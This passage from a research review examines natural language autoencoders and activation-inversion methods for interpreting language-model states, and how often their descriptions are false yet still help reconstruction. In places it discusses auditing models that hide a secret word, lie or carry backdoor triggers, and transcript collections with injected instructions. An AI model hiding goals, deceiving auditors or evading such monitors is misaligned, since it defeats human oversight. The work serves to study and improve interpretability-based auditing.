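Here *h*ₛ is the activation at an earlier position *s*, and training sets the matrices *K* and *V* and the number *τ*. Positions whose transformed activation points in a similar direction to *h*ₜ get more weight. With this vector, descriptions of old prose revealed its historical period more often, but results on the other tests barely changed.

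Bazzani and Mossing also tried a more direct approach, giving the verbalizer the activations from 12 consecutive positions. The resulting descriptions copied more of the text, with the longest match averaging 11.2 consecutive tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Copying is effective because a short quotation is enough to recover most of the variance at a position. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, while this NLA reached about 0.8. However, such a quotation adds nothing to what a reader can already see in the transcript.

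Another change reduces computation by averaging the activations in a window of tokens, after scaling each to length 1, so that one description covers the whole window. Whether this works depends on how widely the model spreads the information across tokens. A secret word showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, so widening the window always diluted it. When the model had invented a result for a task it could not complete, any position in the invented passage was about equally likely to reveal this. Widening the window then helped by averaging out the unrelated details of each position, until the window extended beyond the passage. An NLA trained partly on windows of 4 to 256 tokens worked better on wide windows.

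The remaining change alters the reward. After 500 rounds of normal training, Bazzani and Mossing trained for another 50 with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that scored each description from 1 to 9. The judge checked claims about the text against the text itself, and claims about what would follow against four continuations sampled from the model. It ignored claims that it could not check. A description with score *s* received an extra

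0.0213 × (*s* − 5)/4,

a factor chosen so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Accuracy on checkable claims rose substantially, though the verbalizer became less likely to report injected concepts.

Bazzani and Mossing had to introduce the judge late in training. When they used it throughout, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. The baseline described one announcement as an event promoting a Korean language club at a named university, and got the university wrong. The verbalizer trained with the judge from the start described an "academic event or presentation announcement". Even when used for a short period, the judge supervises only claims about text. It neither rewards nor penalizes claims about what the model was planning, so it doesn't directly train the verbalizer to get them right.

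### When more training makes a description less useful

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their scores during 12 training runs across four versions of the method. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions improved only in some respects.

| What the description should reveal | Score after the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model was trained to hide | Kept rising for most of training |
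| A concept injected into the activations | Kept rising for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Flat |
| The age group of a blog's author | Flat |
| The period in which a piece of prose was written | Fell |
| A plausible method behind the answer to a maths problem | Fell |

They offer a different explanation for each pattern. Where scores kept rising, the verbalizer was still learning. Where scores were flat, the activation may not contain much more information. The hint test, for instance, requires knowing how the model would have answered under other circumstances, and an activation may hold little information about that. Where scores fell, the information is probably in the activation but contributes little to rebuilding it. Because a description has limited room, further training replaces such information with whatever reduces the reconstruction error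 more, such as phrases from the text.

This is another case of the small but decisive coordinate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their five scores rise with FVE, but they used different tests and larger models. Together, the two sets of results suggest that researchers should decide when to stop training based on tests that resemble the intended use. Choosing by reconstruction score would have meant picking the last version in every run.

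### Choosing which tokens to read

Reading every position of a long transcript is impractical, so researchers have to choose which positions to read. Earlier studies read the last token before an answer, or eight evenly spaced tokens. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether other choices work better. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every position in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained attempts to slip the model unauthorised instructions, and the other two contained models that lied or hid a word. A judge model decided whether each description was about the relevant threat.

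In three of the collections, only 1.3 to 30% of positions gave a relevant description, so describing positions chosen at random would mostly be wasted effort. The relevant descriptions were highly concentrated. In one collection, descriptions at positions inside the planted instruction were relevant 13 to 66 times as often as those elsewhere.

The researchers then tested 13 signals that might predict where the relevant positions are. These signals take little compute because they come from a single run of the target model. They include how improbable each token was and how far the activation moved from the previous position. Signals based on the activations usually worked best. But a simple classifier beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and collection. It used only a token's position in the transcript and whether the token belonged to the system message, the user,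 the reply or the formatting between them. On three of the four collections, reading the best 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all, where success meant getting a description about the threat.

Each collection puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the classifier learned which part from other transcripts in the same collection. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar threat would have no such examples. Still, some positions seem more informative in general. Bazzani and Mossing found secret words mostly at the token that opens the model's reply. Chalnev noticed that descriptions at full stops often summarise the preceding sentence, while those elsewhere tend to reflect only the last few words.

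### Content that may not fit into words

All these remedies will work only if a better verbalizer can put the missing information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some of it may be impossible to verbalize, though they call this concern speculative. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect the trigger in its activations, and a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model might have the same limitation. They add that this hasn't obviously hindered their audits so far, but an audit would not normally reveal what its tools had missed.

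In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a sum of a small number of the J-lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. The sum accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. For vectors that represent single concepts, the median share was 6 to 7%.

That small share largely determines what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another in the activations. Swapping only the part along the J-lens directions put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remaining part at the same strength.

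The measurement covers only what the target model is ready to say, so it doesn't show that 90% of an activation cannot be described. A separate verbalizer can learn to describe things that the target model would not mention. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in the past tense. Its predictions followed the tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words of the J-lens unless the question was about when the events took place. The model was using a property that it wasn't ready to name, even though English has a word for it. The lens also underestimates what the model could say in a phrase, because it is limited to single tokens.

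An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 shows how much of an activation the reconstructor, itself a language model, can rebuild from a description. A person reading the same description may learn much less, because the reconstructor computes things that the text does not mention. If a description quoted "4 * 7 =", the reconstructor would process those symbols much as the target model did, and its activation might then encode 28. The reconstruction would be accurate even though 28 appears nowhere in the text.

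A low score on some fact is just as ambiguous. The products that Chalnev's verbalizer failed to report are easy to write down, so the failure must have come from its training rather than the limits of English. To show that something is hard to put into words, researchers would have to find it in the activation by other means, such as a probe, and then show that even a verbalizer trained specifically to report it fails to do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such test for backdoor triggers, the example that raised the concern.

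## Why a good reconstruction does not make a description true

It is tempting to treat an NLA's high reconstruction score as evidence that its description is true, by an argument like this:

1. The description lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation.
2. The reconstructor takes the description in its ordinary English meaning.
3. False claims would spoil the reconstruction.

Conclusion: the description is true.

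False claims in a description often don't make the reconstruction worse, and some improve it. This is true even though released NLAs rebuild activations fairly well and their reconstructors seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the description.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to the argument as a whole. A sentence can distinguish an activation from others, which is all the reconstructor needs, without correctly describing what the activation does in the model's computation.

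Suppose we describe a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If so, we could delete the remark about bad news without lowering the score, or replace it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The replacement would affect the score only by changing the rebuilt vector, so a description with the false remark would score about as well as one with the true remark if both led to nearly the same vector.

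The Dallas sentence gives another example. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, they would score the same, but only the first gives a clue to how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

One reply is that the wording of a description can affect the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of one state, rebuilt a vector from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. Its answers changed in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld answer that the edit only led the reconstructor to a different vector. The researchers learned what that vector does from watching the model, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld propose using such edits as a routine check. If changing a clause does not change the reconstruction,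 the clause should be marked as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer with the difference and see whether the model's behaviour matches the clause.

This argument shows that a false remark could go unpenalized, but not how often that happens. Researchers have measured this for claims about the input text, because anyone can check those against the text. They have no similar reference for checking claims about what a model intends.

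### Whether the reconstructor reads ordinary English

The pair could instead be using a private code, in which the wording helps the reconstructor even though its ordinary meaning is false. Researchers look for such codes by rewording a description while keeping its meaning, which should break any code that depends on particular words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

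In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï had another model rewrite descriptions from a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Damage is the distance a rewrite moves the reconstruction, as a share of the distance to the reconstruction for a different conversation. Across 60 conversations, the median damage was 2.1%. About 5% of the rewrites did more than 25% damage, and a person reading them could not have told which ones. The rewriter was also a Qwen2.5-7B model, so it may share some habits with the verbalizer.

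Shuffling the words of a description did 15.2% damage to the reconstruction. Denamganaï concludes that any conventions the describer and reconstructor share concern word order. But a reconstructor with no private conventions would also do worse on shuffled words, because word order matters in ordinary English.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on a released NLA for the same model. The score is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that mismatched pairs get 0 and a perfect copy gets 1:

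score = (cosine − chance) / (1 − chance).

The original descriptions scored 0.84.

| Change to the description | Score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words such as "the" masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The general sense of the description therefore accounts for most of the score. Readers outside the pair can also use it. Lek and colleagues gave descriptions from four released NLAs to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that had no part in training the NLAs. Given only a description, it chose the real continuation of the source text from ten options 97 to 99% of the time.

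Paraphrasing cannot expose every kind of code, because it preserves false claims along with true ones. If a description names the wrong Korean chronicle, so will a faithful paraphrase. A reconstructor that still works on paraphrases is using the description's meaning, but that meaning may be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the FVE fell substantially when they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictory claims. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, so the reconstructor was probably using some false ones, although the rewrites may also have removed true information.

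### Private codes in a synthetic setting

A code is easier to find if one knows exactly what an activation should contain. Dingeto trained small models from scratch on 120,000 stories that follow a fixed template. Each story mentions a person, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Each activation comes from a point between the object and the activity. An NLA describes the activation by filling in all five details, including the two that the story has not reached yet.

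Dingeto changes one stated detail at a time and counts that detail as grounded if the score falls by more than 0.05. The reconstruction depends on a grounded detail, but that detail may still be false. The full description in the example below scored 0.94.

| Detail in the description | Detail in the story | Fall in score when changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
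| market | forest | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| paint | juggle (comes later) | 0.14 | false, grounded |
| shell | bead (comes later) | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

The reconstruction depended on three false details, and the one true detail contributed almost nothing. "Paint" mattered most, although no activity had come up yet. A false word like this can still help the reconstruction if the verbalizer uses it consistently enough for the reconstructor to learn what else in the activation it stands for.

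Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, across two templates. Where they appeared, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this pair's output. For the details that carried a code, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so a generally weaker reconstructor does not explain the drop. The result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor had trained on differently worded sentences.

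It is unclear how far this applies to NLAs of real language models. The synthetic descriptions can vary in only five words, so using a false word is one of the few ways the pair can add extra information. A released verbalizer writes whole paragraphs, and its training penalizes drifting from its original style. The tests on released NLAs have found little sign of codes, apart from the small share of rewrites that did unexplained damage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough further training would probably turn the descriptions into a code.

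### How much a false claim lowers the score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time from descriptions written by their verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which gives some support to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that a description is true. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. For example, the wrong title for a Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

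Šekrst and Geld think these results show that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text rather than whether it is true. On average, true claims about a text are the closest to it, followed by related false claims and then unrelated ones. Closeness alone would therefore produce the same order, even if the reconstructor were not sensitive to truth.

Dingeto had another language model pick out 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA and replace each with a false alternative, rather than delete it. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.9%. A looser threshold of 0.02 gave 4.2%, and a stricter one of 0.10 gave 1.6%. The edits had to change only the claim itself. A different editing model often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

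The 2.1% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 7.5%. This estimate is rough, because specific claims may be easier or harder to detect than topics. Even at 7.5%, most of the specific claims would have no measurable influence on the score.

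The verbalizer may be generating false details because it cannot recover the real ones. Linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activation, meaning that a linear probe cannot find them, although in principle the activation still identifies the whole prompt. Some details also become readable in later layers. For 316 false claims whose correct answer was a single token, Dingeto looked for that token with the logit lens. It was among the top 50 words in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1% at the last layer tested.

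Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare candidate descriptions. It turned each one into a vector, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, but it won only 60.2% of the time against copies of itself in which one claim had changed, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". Over 35 conversations, the standard error was 6.7 points and the 95% interval was 47.1 to 72.8%, so the second result is not clearly better than guessing.

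The geometry explains why such a small edit hardly matters. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22°. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6°, nearly at right angles to the existing error. The new error *e* therefore satisfies

cos *e* = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives an increase of only about 0.06°. Denamganaï measured the same average increase for the one-claim edits. Light paraphrases, which kept every claim, increased the error by 1.78° on average. The reconstruction therefore suffered about thirty times as much from a true statement in new words as from a false one in almost the same words.

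There is some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to meaning. The original description gave the better reconstruction 60.2% of the time when the edit made a claim false, but only 48 to 51% of the time when the edit replaced a word mechanically, without necessarily making a claim false. The experiment may also underestimate what the reconstructor can do, because it treats the verbalizer's own description as true, although many of the claims in such descriptions are false. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, for example, swapping one for the other replaces one false claim with another, and even a perfect test of truth would not favor the original.

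### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims from the four released NLAs were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims made up more than half of the words. For example, a source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but one description listed Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

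The figures probably overstate how many claims are false. A claim counts as supported only if the source states or implies it, so a correct claim about what the model is about to write could count as unsupported.

Studies disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that their confabulation index rose with the FVE. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B and 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B. But the index measures more than confabulation:

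index = ½ (*R*/*R*₀ + *D*/*D*₀).

*R* is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, *D* is the number of writing defects per description, and *R*₀ and *D*₀ are their values after the warm start. Writing defects include repetition, unfinished sentences and statements that conflict with each other.

Most of the index's rise seems to come from worse writing. *R* started high and rose by at most about 11 percentage points, while *D* at least roughly doubled. Raising *R* from 73 to 84% adds 0.08 to the index, whereas doubling *D* adds 0.5. The writing of Anthropic's NLAs also got worse, so the studies agree on this point.

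The two studies still differ, with a modest rise in unsupported claims in one and a flat rate in the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude models, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and counted only claims about the context that the judge could verify. Lek and colleagues studied much smaller models and used another judge and a broader definition. The different judges probably do not fully explain the difference, because a third study also found a decline in Qwen2.5-7B with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. None of these studies used the same judge to score both kinds of NLA throughout training.

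### Similar scores from very different descriptions

The third study, by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, is about initialization. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. One NLA started from ordinary summaries, and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made implausible. Lek and colleagues cite the study as evidence that NLAs can reach similar reconstruction accuracy even when their descriptions differ in plausibility.

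| Warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, but one made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. A user who saw only their FVEs would have little reason to prefer the one that made plausible claims more often.

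Training did remove some useless content. In another run, Claude ended every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer stopped writing this within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But an implausible claim can survive if it varies with the source text, because the reconstructor can learn what it indicates.

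A few true words may also account for most of a reconstruction's accuracy. Even the implausible summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, the part about the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. This fits the earlier finding that a short quotation is enough to recover most of the variance. The experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the original setup, so they don't show how strongly the warm start affects larger NLAs.

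### Reading for themes and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes in the descriptions and don't recommend taking every sentence literally, because they found that claims about the general subject of a text are more often true than claims about names or details. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's claims about themes are true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for other details. The probes and the masking tests also suggest that activations and descriptions carry the general topic better than the specifics. Still, by these figures, about a third of the thematic claims are wrong.

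Repetition is the other guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, which makes sense if invented details vary at random from one description to the next. But, as with an oracle's repeated answers, this check would miss consistent mistakes. Neighbouring activations also share much of their content, so the ten descriptions are not independent evidence.

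Both rules come from claims about the input, which readers can check for themselves. Auditors usually want to know something else, such as whether the model suspects a test or has a hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as sources of hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree but point out that those checks are weakest for the auditors' questions. They recommend listing claims about a state's purpose separately from claims that merely identify it, and publishing the error rate for checkable claims next to the FVE. They would assume, as a precaution, that the error rate is at least as high for claims nobody can check. Denamganaï notes that a reconstructor might do either better or worse on claims about a model's processing than on claims about its input.

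### Training the target model instead of its reader

The obvious remedy is to train the verbalizer better, and Bazzani and Mossing's judge did reduce false claims about the text. Dingeto tried to do something similar by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded statements, without checking claims against the source. The reward went up, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit stayed at 2.0 to 2.5%. The verbalizer had learned to raise its measured score by merging and rearranging its sentences. Sampling five descriptions and having a judge choose the most truthful one lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

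Dingeto therefore changes the target model. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to one of its layers during training. They predict chosen facts about the input, such as which words from a fixed list have recently appeared. The model trains on

total loss = language-modelling loss + *w* × classifier loss,

where *w* sets how much the classifiers count. This rewards the model for keeping the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Because a model and its classifiers could also adapt to each other, Dingeto measures success with new probes that took no part in the training.

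An alternative was to train the target model so that its activations came closer to their reconstructions. This made a good score easier to achieve by removing from the activations whatever the reconstructions lacked. The model still predicted text as well as before, but new probes could no longer find facts that had been readable in its activations. RECAP avoids this problem because the correct answers come from the input text.

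In the synthetic stories, new probes could read the person, place and object every time, and the model's loss rose by 0.001. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and their claims were grounded under both the paired and the independent reconstructor. No private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The NLAs still invented details the story had not reached, but the reconstruction no longer depended on them.

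The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. With 64 chosen words, new probes for whether a word had appeared scored 0.97 to 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for a model trained without the classifiers. A new verbalizer was right about 44% of the words it named, up from 6%, but it mentioned only 29% of the chosen words that were present, up from 7%. It also still made claims that were grounded but false. The gap between the share of claims that were grounded and the share that were true narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points. Larger reconstructors, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not eliminate the difference between what the probes could read and what the verbalizer wrote.

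However, a probe can check the verbalizer's claims. When Dingeto used a probe to rank claims about the chosen words, it ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the control model. For these words, an auditor could therefore rely on the probe and ignore the verbalizer's prose.

The loss rises more when the model has to keep more words readable. With 64 words, it rose by 0.010, which means the model gave the correct token about 1% less probability, and the uncertainty includes zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which means 13 to 18% less probability. The classifiers also need careful design. With 512 mostly rare words, a simple version got a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes found nothing readable.

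The effect also wears off. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued training on ordinary text, the probe scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps, and by 2,000 steps they were close to the control model's. Applying the classifier loss at every tenth step kept the scores between 0.85 and 0.90. A developer would therefore have to keep the facts readable throughout later training, and could not make them readable in a finished model without training it further.

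RECAP made no difference to words outside the chosen list. Developers must decide in advance which facts to keep readable, and they need correct labels for those facts during training. It is easy to label the words in a text, but much harder to label a model's intentions.

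## Readouts that return a range of possibilities

When a description of an activation names the wrong Korean chronicle, a reader can't tell whether the activation encoded the right name or only that the text was about Korean history. Sampling many descriptions helps distinguish these cases. If they all concern Korean history but each names a different chronicle, the activation probably encodes the subject but not the title.

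Researchers can start from a state and sample inputs that put the target model into nearly the same state. If a detail varies among those inputs, the state doesn't encode it, at least not prominently. Researchers can also start from a description and generate activations that fit it. Differences among these activations show what the description leaves out, but the original activation may well contain that information.

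If a sentence about Houston produces nearly the same activation at "is" as the Dallas sentence, the activation doesn't specify the city. If the two activations differ clearly but the description mentions only a state capital and the answer Austin, the ambiguity about the city comes from the description.

### Why a single answer blurs or invents

Suppose a hidden number is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0, which is always off by 1 and is never the true value. Guessing +1 or −1 at random always gives a realistic value, but half the guesses are off by 2, so the average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. In general, the average squared error of a random draw from the possibilities is twice that of their mean. Training for realism therefore favours invented details, rather than the averages that training on squared error favours.

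Researchers first met this problem with image-recognition networks. In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi inverted such networks by adjusting random pixels until the network's activations matched those for a given photograph. For deep layers, different starting pixels led to visibly different images. In 2016 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network to produce the image directly from the activations. It minimised squared error, so it returned roughly the average of all compatible images, which was blurry wherever they differed. They later added a reward for realism, which made the images sharper, but some of the new detail came from what the second network had learned about photographs in general. In 2020 Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Björn Ommer used an invertible network, one that can run in both directions, to separate the information a representation keeps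 from the information it discards. By varying only the discarded information, they could produce a set of images that the original network represents alike.

Blur in an image shows that detail is missing, but text has no equivalent. A verbalizer can write "a Korean chronicle", but if it names a specific one, readers can't tell from the name whether it came from the activation or from the verbalizer's training. A better generator makes lost information harder to notice, because its output is complete and plausible however little survived. Repeated sampling can reveal the loss if the samples cover the real range of possibilities.

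### Inputs that lead to nearly the same state

In exact arithmetic, different prompts almost never give the same activation, so the set of inputs behind a state usually has only one member. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore allow a tolerance. For an activation *z*, they want the set

*B* = { *x* : *D*(*f*(*x*), *z*) ≤ *ε* },

where *f*(*x*) is the activation that input *x* produces, *D* is a distance and *ε* is the tolerance. In their arithmetic and counting studies, *D* is the length of the difference divided by the length of *z*, and *ε* is 0.1.

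Nobody can list every possible input, so the researchers train a decoder, a small language model that receives *z* and writes inputs that might have produced it. They add randomness to get varied samples, then run each sample through the target model and measure how far its activation is from *z*. An NLA's description has no such check, because only the paired reconstructor scores it.

One of their target models is a two-layer transformer that counts how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one example, the letter "g" occurred three times. Partway through the first layer, every close sample also had "g" as its letter, but strings with four g's were about as close as strings with three. At the end of that layer, only strings with three were within the tolerance. In the next layer, the model copies information to the final colon, where it predicts the answer. There the samples still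 had a count of three, but the letter was sometimes "c" or "m". The model had kept the count and largely dropped the letter, which was no longer needed for the prediction. To find this with probes, someone would have to think of testing for both the letter and the count.

In a model that adds three-digit numbers, some states record the two tens digits separately, except when those digits add up to 9. The samples then include 7 + 2, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4, so the state holds only the sum. A sum of 9 is the only case in which a carry from the ones column also changes the hundreds column. The samples showed that the model often lacks this carry when it predicts the first digit, which explained all its mistakes on that digit.

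The range of possibilities a state leaves open depends on the tolerance. For the sum 920 + 878, samples at a tight tolerance had 9 and 8 as the hundreds digits and 2 and 7 as the tens digits. At a looser tolerance, the tens digits could be any pair that adds up to 9. At an even looser tolerance, the sum of the hundreds digits and the sum of the tens digits were both only approximately right.

Looking only at the closest samples can mislead. At the plus sign in one problem, the closest samples all had the same two leading digits as the original, in one order or the other, which could suggest that the state recorded them. But activations at that position differed by at most 0.0184 between any two inputs in the task, and when the researchers replaced the activation with its average, the model's output hardly changed.

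Missing samples are a more serious problem, because they make a state look more informative than it is. For the addition task, the researchers took eight activations and calculated how likely the decoder was to write each of the 810,000 possible inputs. They found no compatible input with an unusually low probability. This check can't be repeated for ordinary text, so the researchers recommend constructing counterexamples by hand. The decoder also imitates its training inputs, so if they are all addition problems, every sample will be one too, whatever the activation contains.

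Huang and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had used several specialised techniques to work out what 26 attention heads do in one grammatical task. The samples suggested a different interpretation for only three of the heads. The largest model they tested has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Searching for the best match

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator for a much larger target model, Qwen3.6-27B. The generator starts as a copy of the target model and first learns to write texts that go with a given activation or any other direction. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to the highest cosine between that direction and the target model's activations on the text. This scoring uses no learned reconstructor.

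On activations from unseen web text, a single sample reached an average cosine of 0.80 with the target, with the mean activation subtracted. The best of 64 samples reached 0.87, which is still about 30° from the target. The best match in ten million tokens of real text averaged 0.60. An independent language model assigned slightly higher probability to the samples than to the passages the activations came from, so the close matches aren't gibberish.

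But the reward depends on the single closest match, not on how much of the range the samples cover. For dictionary directions from a sparse autoencoder, eight samples contained the equivalent of 2.2 distinct texts by one diversity measure, compared with 2.9 for passages found by searching real text. The variation among the samples therefore understates the range of texts that fit a direction. A language model's descriptions of directions covered 38% of the unseen passages that activate them when based on the samples, and 71% when based on real passages.

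For 6.5% of directions, none of 64 samples produced an activation above the threshold. The generator failed much more often on directions that respond to position, such as those for lists and tables, than on directions for topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a position direction alone doesn't specify the context in which it becomes active. If they are right, verbalizers should also perform poorly on these directions.

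A good match shows that a text is sufficient to produce the state, but not which part of the text is responsible. One prompt asked about the large mammal whose name rhymes with "chair" and that appears on a state flag. The generator wrote a sentence about a brown bear on a state flag. The target model may have already inferred "bear", or the generator may have added it because it fits the rest of the sentence. Removing "bear" from the sample would help decide between these explanations if it moved the sample's activation further from the target state. Across 92 such questions, at least one of eight samples contained the unstated fact 50% of the time, compared with 82% for an NLA's descriptions, which were about four times as long.

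### A generative model of states

The diffusion model of Luo and colleagues generates states instead of inputs. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, taken from every position except the opening marker in web documents of up to 2,048 tokens. As before, a real activation *z*₀ is mixed with noise *ε* to give *z*ₜ. The network sees *z*ₜ and *t* and predicts the difference

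*u* = *ε* − *z*₀,

with the mean squared error of the prediction *û* as the training loss. To generate, it moves from noise level *t* to a slightly lower level *t*′:

*z*ₜ′ = *z*ₜ + *û* · (*t*′ − *t*).

This model is also trained on squared error, so each prediction is an average over the activations that could have produced *z*ₜ. The average changes at every step, which keeps the results from blurring. At first it covers all activations. As the noise falls, the current point gets closer to some real activations than to others, and the average covers fewer of them. A different starting noise leads to a different activation.

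Four models with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, all trained on the smaller Llama, followed a regular trend. With *C* for the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the loss was close to

*L* = 0.52 + 435.1 · *C*^(−0.169),

so it takes about 60 times as much computation to halve the distance to the floor of 0.52. The longest run took 5.6 days on a single A100 GPU.

Nobody can tell whether a generated activation is realistic by looking at it, so Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two collections of vectors are in their means and covariances. For the smaller Llama, the best generative model scored 0.53 and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions scored 1.99, while two sets of real activations scored 0.22 against each other. The difference was smaller for the larger Llama, at 5.93 against 6.91, with 2.60 for real activations. Generated and real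 activations also looked alike when plotted along their two strongest directions, but so did the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Neither test would detect a few generated activations that combined features in ways that never occur in real ones.

The model's main use so far is to repair steered activations. After adding a direction, Luo and colleagues mix the steered activation half and half with noise, then use the model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This brings the activation back towards states that normally occur. They tested the method on 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder and on three personality traits. With the repair, text of the same fluency showed more of the intended concept. For an "evil" persona, text steered at strength 3 with the repair was as fluent as text steered at strength 2 without it. In sentiment tests on the smaller Llama, the benefit grew with the computation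 used for training.

The network's internal units can also serve as concept detectors. For each of 113 yes/no properties, the researchers looked for the single unit that best predicted it. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the single number | Smaller Llama | Larger Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Number in the activation itself | 0.77 | 0.77 |
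| Neuron in the Llama model | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Unit in the generative model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The best unit for baseball scored 0.99, and its strongest examples were all about baseball. The best unit for detecting whether one sentence contradicts another scored only 0.74. As with any probe, a high score doesn't show that the Llama model uses the property.

The generative model handles one token at a time, so it can't represent how activations relate across a sentence. It also covers only one layer. A version trained on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama reproduced the middle layer somewhat less well than a model specialised for that layer, with a Fréchet distance of 0.66 rather than 0.55.

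### How a good prior hides a loss

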